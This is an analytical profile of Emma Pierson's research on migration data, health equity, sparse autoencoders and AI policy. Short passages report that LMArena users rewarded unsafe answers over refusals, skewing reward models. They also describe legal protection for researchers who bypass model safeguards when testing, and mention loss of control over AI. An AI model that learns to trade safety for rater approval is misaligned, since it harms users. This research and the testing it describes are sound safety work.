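The US Census Bureau publishes estimates of how many people move from one county to another, but only as five-year figures. More than half of Americans who move stay in the same county, so these tables leave out most moves. Companies that sell consumer data have much finer records. In *Inferring fine-grained migration patterns across the United States*, Agostini, Young and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of data to create MIGRATE, a dataset that estimates how many people moved between every pair of about 218,000 block groups (47.4 billion pairs)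 in each year from 2010 to 2019.

The fine detail comes from Infutor, a company that compiles people's past addresses from voter files, property deeds, credit files and phone books. Its records covered an average of 231 million people a year, in a country of more than 309 million. They overrepresented white, older and rural people and homeowners, and underrepresented renters, poor people, and Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Coverage also got worse over the decade, because records tend to be updated only when a move is reported.

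The team turned the addresses into a table for each year. Each row is the block group where people lived a year earlier, each column is the one where they live now, and people who stayed are on the diagonal. When an address had only a ZIP code, the team divided the person among that area's block groups in proportion to population. They then used iterative proportional fitting to rescale the tables to match census figures.

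A small example shows how it works. Suppose the company's records show 80 people staying in area A and 20 moving from A to B, while 90 stay in B and 10 move from B to A. The census says that A really had 200 residents last year and B had 100, so the method doubles A's row:

| | Now in A | Now in B | Total last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was in A | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Was in B | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total now | 170 | 130 | 300 |

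If the current census populations are 180 and 120, the column totals are now wrong. Multiplying the first column by 180/170 and the second by 120/130 corrects them but throws the row totals slightly off, to about 206 and 94. The method alternates between adjusting the rows and the columns until both match the census.

Agostini and colleagues applied this procedure to county populations after rescaling the table to match the population of each block group, then the numbers of movers and stayers in each state, and then the flows between states. They left county populations until last because these census figures are not fully consistent with one another and the county populations are the most reliable. They also accounted for births, deaths and immigration.

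MIGRATE agrees almost perfectly with the figures that went into it, which shows only that the rescaling worked. It also nearly eliminates Infutor's demographic biases, but that result largely reflects the rescaling too. The team measured those biases by multiplying each block group's estimated population by the census share of, for example, Black residents, so accurate block group populations almost guarantee accurate totals for each demographic group. Those totals don't show whether MIGRATE captures the moves of Black residents correctly.

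In a harder test, the team compared MIGRATE's estimates with census flows between counties, which it had not used as an input. MIGRATE's error was 91% lower than that of the raw Infutor data, even after the team had scaled Infutor up to the national population. That figure probably overstates MIGRATE's accuracy, because most people stay in the same county and MIGRATE already matches every county's population. For the share of a county's residents who had recently moved in, the error fell by 50%, and the correlation with the census was about 0.72. This is a solid improvement, but the estimates are still far from precise. The test is also not fully independent, because the census survey behind the county flows supplied some of MIGRATE's inputs.

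Nobody has true figures for moves between block groups, so the most detailed estimates remain unchecked. The raw data contain only about 13 million such moves a year, or one for every 3,500 pairs of block groups, so the estimate for any single pair is unreliable. Rescaling also can't correct errors inside a block group. If Infutor misses the renters on a street more often than the homeowners, and renters move more, MIGRATE will understate how many people left. The dataset is more reliable for totals across many pairs, such as all the moves out of one neighborhood.

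The team used it to study two California wildfires. In the year after the Camp Fire of November 2018, which destroyed more than 18,000 buildings, 46% of residents moved out of block groups in the burned area. That was at least three times the rate in nearby block groups, the rest of the county or California as a whole. After the Tubbs Fire of October 2017, the figure was 37%. County figures hardly changed after either fire. They are five-year averages, include many people the fires did not affect, and leave out moves within a county. Of the people who left the burned areas, 54% after the Camp Fire and 77% after the Tubbs Fire stayed in the affected counties. Earlier research found a similar level of departures after the Camp Fire, which gives the estimate some outside support.

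The detail also matters for research on inequality, because county averages don't show that people from poorer block groups in richer counties tended to move to other poor block groups.

### Honors and grants

Pierson was named a Rising Star in EECS in 2018, while she was a doctoral student. It was her first national honor in computer science, and the program prepares women in electrical engineering and computer science for academic careers. Forbes then put her on its 30 Under 30 list for science. Schmidt Sciences dates the listing to 2019 and an older Hertz Foundation profile dates it to 2020, probably because Forbes released its 2020 list in December 2019. MIT Technology Review named her one of its 35 Innovators Under 35 in 2021.

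The National Science Foundation gave Pierson a CAREER award in 2022, a grant for early-career faculty who combine research with teaching. By June 2023, according to Franchi and colleagues, she also had funding from Google, LinkedIn, a charitable fund called the Future Fund, and the Canadian research organization CIFAR, which made her an Azrieli Global Scholar through a program for early-career researchers. Samsung has named her an AI Researcher of the Year, an award for young scientists.

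Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, chose her for its 2023 class of AI2050 Early Career Fellows. Cornell Tech's *Prof. Emma Pierson Named AI2050 Fellow* (2024) reported that she was one of 19 fellows and would receive $300,000 over two years for a project on using large language models to improve health equity.

### Collaborators and students

Pierson told Schmidt Sciences that she particularly enjoys working with people a "medium distance" from her own field, who share some of its language but not all of it. She also likes to work with someone who knows the data well, because every dataset has quirks that can ruin an analysis and that people discover only through painful experience. The economist Maria Fitzpatrick joined the computer scientists on MIGRATE.

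Nikhil Garg, a professor at Cornell Tech, is a frequent co-author. Besides MIGRATE, he and Pierson worked with Benjamin Laufer on detecting disparities in services that have too little capacity to meet every request. They also worked with J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira, later a co-author of the dashcam study, on *Trucks Don't Mean Trump* (2022). That project used 16 million guesses about whether a neighborhood had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden, each based on a street photograph, to identify features that misled people, such as pickup trucks. Gabriel Agostini, the doctoral student who led MIGRATE, had earlier helped with the dashcam data.

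Divya Shanmugam came to Cornell Tech as a postdoctoral researcher after a doctorate at MIT. She and Pierson developed a way to compare how common a condition is in different groups when many cases are missing from medical records, and applied it to intimate partner violence. The method assumes that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whatever group they belong to.

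Rajiv Movva, one of Pierson's doctoral students, worked with her, Shanmugam and Garg on a 2023 study of 418,000 emergency department visits. Hospitals often record Indian and Chinese patients as Asian. The team found that the accuracy of medical risk scores often varied more within such broad categories than between them. Movva has since begun studying language models, and he and Pierson have worked on them with Garg and with Jon Kleinberg, a Cornell computer scientist known for his research on networks.

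## Her work on language models and her public views on AI

A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system that learns to read and write language from large amounts of text. In *Using large language models to promote health equity*, Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers had concentrated on how LLMs might harm disadvantaged patients and neglected how the models might help them. Pierson and her 14 co-authors, who included Obermeyer, Mullainathan and Koh from her earlier projects, first posted the article in December 2023, and the journal NEJM AI published it in 2025.

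To support the claim, they collected 27,019 papers on language models from January 2018 to October 2023 and found 2,016 that also used a word such as "fairness," "bias" or "disparities." Three of the authors independently read the titles and abstracts of 100 random papers from this group. Forty were about equity in the judgment of at least one reader, since the search had also caught papers that used "bias" in a technical sense. Of the 40, 34 (85%) did not focus on opportunities.

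With only 40 papers, the margin of error runs from about 71% to 93%. The search words probably also skewed the result, because people who study harms often write about "bias" and "fairness," while a paper about translating hospital letters might contain none of the seven. The count also covered language models in every field, not just medicine. Papers on harms very likely outnumbered the others, but perhaps by less than they did in the count.

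### Opportunities and the case for caution

One opportunity is to detect human bias in text. Doctors describe Black patients as "difficult" more often than they do white patients, and researchers have often found such language by searching for specific words. Because an LLM can take context into account, it may also identify notes that cast doubt on a patient's honesty without using any of those words.

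LLMs can also turn free text into tables. Researchers have traditionally extracted details of patients' housing, employment and insurance from clinical notes by hand, and activists have tracked gender-based violence by reading news articles. According to Schmidt Sciences, Pierson's AI2050 project uses LLMs to build structured databases on health equity and looks for further uses of the models.

The authors also wanted LLMs to give people health information that is otherwise hard to get. For example, a model could explain a diagnostic report in plain language or answer a patient's question in the patient's own language.

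A 2024 study that Pierson and her co-authors cite provides good evidence for caution. Travis Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and found that it stereotyped patients by race and gender when it wrote example cases. Its suggested diagnoses and treatments also varied with these traits. A model like that could fail to detect the biases it shares with doctors. Medical chatbots could also widen the gap in care if poor patients got an error-prone chatbot while richer patients still saw a doctor.

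Pierson and colleagues accepted that LLMs are biased, but argued that even a biased model can help find bias, as earlier work on stigmatizing language in medical records had shown. They wanted developers to test medical chatbots on real questions from underserved patients and in several languages. They said that LLMs should add to existing care, not replace clinicians. They asked policymakers to support tools for underserved people through research grants and government purchasing, because markets are unlikely to reward such tools.

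This reply is convincing for detecting bias and building datasets, because researchers can check a sample of the model's labels by hand and correct for its errors, much as Franchi's team did with police cars. It is weaker for health advice, because a patient without a doctor has nobody to check the chatbot's answer and no existing care for it to add to.

Pierson made the argument more broadly in her interview with Schmidt Sciences. She said people who care about equity should ask "what uses are we going to apply this to from the outset?" She gave the example of a program that helps an insurance company deny claims in bulk, and said that making its notes slightly fairer would never turn it into a tool for equity.

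Her knee study illustrates the point, since much of its gain came from training a network to predict patients' pain instead of the radiologists' grade. But the insurance program is an easy case. A program that picks out patients for extra care has a good purpose but can still do harm if it overlooks the sickest people in one group. Pierson said that people should not think only about correcting bias, though she did not dismiss that work.

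### Finding hypotheses in text

A program trained on thousands of headlines and their click counts can learn to predict clicks, but its calculations may not show researchers what readers liked. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method designed to address this problem. Movva and Kenny Peng of Cornell were joint first authors, and Pierson was the senior author.

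An existing program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, but a single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognize. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites a dense representation like this one as a few active features, many of which people can describe in words. For each text, it keeps only its strongest few features and tries to rebuild the embedding from those alone. Training minimizes

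‖e − ê‖²

where e is the original embedding and ê is the rebuilt one. Any one headline touches on only a few ideas, so the network tends to do best by giving each feature one idea, such as cats or climate change.

The network has not used the clicks so far. The researchers next fit a regression that predicts clicks from the features, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They adjust the penalty until 20 features remain. For each one, an LLM reads 10 texts that activate the feature strongly and 10 that activate it weakly, and describes the difference in a phrase. It makes three attempts, and the researchers keep the phrase that best separates 200 sample texts. That phrase becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

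Finally, an LLM labels new texts using only the phrases, and the researchers check whether the labels predict the outcome. A hypothesis passes only if it still predicts the outcome after they adjust for the other 19. They also use a stricter significance threshold because they are testing 20 hypotheses.

The team also proved a result about when a phrase can stand in for a feature. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that have something and texts that don't. Then

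S(phrase) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m)/q

Here m measures how well the phrase and the feature match. It is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts fitting the phrase that activate the feature, and the share of texts activating the feature that fit the phrase. q is close to 1 when the phrase and the feature are both rare. If a feature's S is 0.16, the formula guarantees a difference for the phrase only when m is above about 84%. In the headline data, the differences for all but one of the successful phrases were 0.16 or smaller. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining the method's design than for guaranteeing its results, which must be confirmed mainly by the test on new texts.

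The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. Of the 20 hypotheses, 15 passed the test on about 4,400 new pairs. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked won 16 percentage points more often than others, and those with a direct question to the reader won 12 points less often. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. Analyzing the speeches cost $1.29, compared with about $11 and $70 for the two other methods that relied most on LLMs.

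The phrases can also be more informative than word counts. An earlier study of Congress found that Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more than Republicans did, but this does not show whether Democrats supported or opposed the companies. Movva and colleagues found that speeches criticizing oil companies were more likely to come from Democrats.

The 45 successes include some near-duplicates; the headline list, for example, counts being surprised and a surprising outcome separately. The results also don't prove cause and effect. Although Upworthy assigned headlines to readers at random, surprising headlines may differ from others in more than surprise. Chance also affects which hypotheses the method finds. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders with different random starting points often learn different features. Testing on new texts can rule out false hypotheses but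 can't recover true ones that the network missed.

### Known and unknown concepts

Researchers had used sparse autoencoders mainly to understand how LLMs work internally, and by 2025 some had lost confidence in them. One large evaluation used 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the LLM's own internal numbers. In another evaluation, researchers tried to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Asking the model to do so worked better than strengthening the matching feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

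Peng, Movva, Pierson and two co-authors replied in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that these tasks all began with a concept the researchers already had in mind. They expected sparse autoencoders to do worse at such tasks, because rewriting an LLM's internal numbers as a few features can only lose information. But when nobody knows which concept matters, researchers can't tell a classifier what to detect, and a sparse autoencoder can give them a list of candidates. An unreliable feature also does less damage in that setting, because once researchers have got an idea from it, they can label the texts for that idea directly and stop using the feature.

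Pierson had earlier worked with concepts that people choose in advance. In 2020 she co-authored a paper on concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether each chosen concept is present and then use those estimates to make a prediction.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the evidence, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, and one of their two main examples of success was their own method. They also cited newer studies in which sparse autoencoders did well with known concepts, so the boundary is not sharp. Someone could accept the distinction and still think the most important problems, such as steering a model's behavior, involve known concepts. Peng and colleagues answered that many questions in medicine, social science and the auditing of AI involve unknown ones.

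The lead over other methods may also have shrunk. The competing methods in the 2025 tests used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and the team said such models could work with only a few examples at a time. Today's LLMs can handle far more text and reason about it better.

Other researchers have since built on the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds a way to account for other variables, such as the policy area of a speech. If one party makes an argument more often in health debates and the other makes it more often in defense debates, the two patterns can cancel out in the overall average. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines features from a sparse autoencoder with formal statistical tests. Slides from a 2026 conference of the NBER, an American economics research organization,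 list HypotheSAEs among the tools that could help economists discover what to measure.

### What people reward in AI responses

Developers train language models on preference data, which record which of two AI responses people preferred, but usually not why. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the reasons. Pierson was again the senior author.

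For each pair of responses, the team subtracted one embedding from the other to capture how the two responses differed. The autoencoder represented these differences using 32 features, about four of them active for any one pair, and an LLM described each feature. The team then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant because people often prefer longer responses.

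They studied seven datasets, leaving out questions with a correct answer, such as math problems. LMArena is a website where visitors compare responses from different models. HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic, the creators of PRISM and Community Alignment asked people to talk with models about their values, and the Reddit data reflect users' votes on replies. These are some of the results:

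| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

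The LMArena result on refusals was the most worrying. In the examples where this feature was strongest, the team found that one response had rightly refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe material. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. The people who rated responses for HH-RLHF preferred the opposite, so a developer who mixes the two datasets may be training a model on conflicting preferences.

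Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the sustainability result, because about three quarters of the participants described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggested that participants disliked the subject being raised when it was irrelevant to their question. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it.

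The team then tried to repair the LMArena data. They first used it to train a reward model, a program that scores responses in place of a human judge. On the safety questions of a standard test, the model picked the right response only 8.9% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. After the researchers swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other areas such as math.

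That is a large gain from a small change, although the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment used a small reward model, and the team did not train a chatbot with it. Swapping labels also replaces the users' judgment with the researchers'. Few people would object to that when a request is plainly criminal, but LMArena users also marked down responses that avoided sexual content, where the right label is more open to dispute.

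The same swaps changed LMArena's rankings of AI models, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against a previously equal rival from 50% to about 66%.

The features only partly explain what people wanted. On average, their improvement over guessing was about two thirds of a reward model's. The team also checked the features against 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment participants had written for their choices. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

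Tastes also differed between people. Most Community Alignment participants preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues suggested that developers tailor responses to individuals on harmless matters such as formatting but not on politics, where doing so could create echo chambers. Learning a person's formatting preferences from 16 conversations only slightly improved predictions of that person's choices.

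### AI policy and science funding

In July 2025 Pierson and 19 co-authors published an article in *Science* on basing AI policy on evidence. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was the lead author. The group wanted governments to encourage companies to test AI models before release, with help from outsiders, and to make large companies disclose more about their safety practices. They also called for better monitoring of harm after release.

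Another proposal was legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models in good faith. To find out how easily someone could misuse a model, researchers often have to get around its safeguards, which can break the company's terms of service and expose them to bans or lawsuits. The proposals also included stronger general defenses, such as better cybersecurity, and more effort to find out where experts agree.

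Pierson and her co-authors acknowledged that calls for evidence can become an excuse for delay, noting that tobacco companies had used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. They argued that governments should help to produce the missing evidence instead of waiting for it. They left the harder question of how much evidence should trigger which rules to later work. Pierson put her name to all of these proposals, but it is not possible to tell which of them came from her.

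Pierson is an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded to work on AI that remains beneficial to people. Her funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support research on catastrophic risks from AI. She does not appear to have made a public statement of her own on such risks. The Science article mentions them only briefly, citing an international report that found partial evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks and for loss of control over AI.

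She and Leah Pierson wrote a letter to Nature calling on charitable foundations to protect science from the Trump administration's cuts (listed in Ground News' *Philanthropic foundations must step in to shield science from Trump's cuts*, 2025). Her own research has relied on both federal and philanthropic money.
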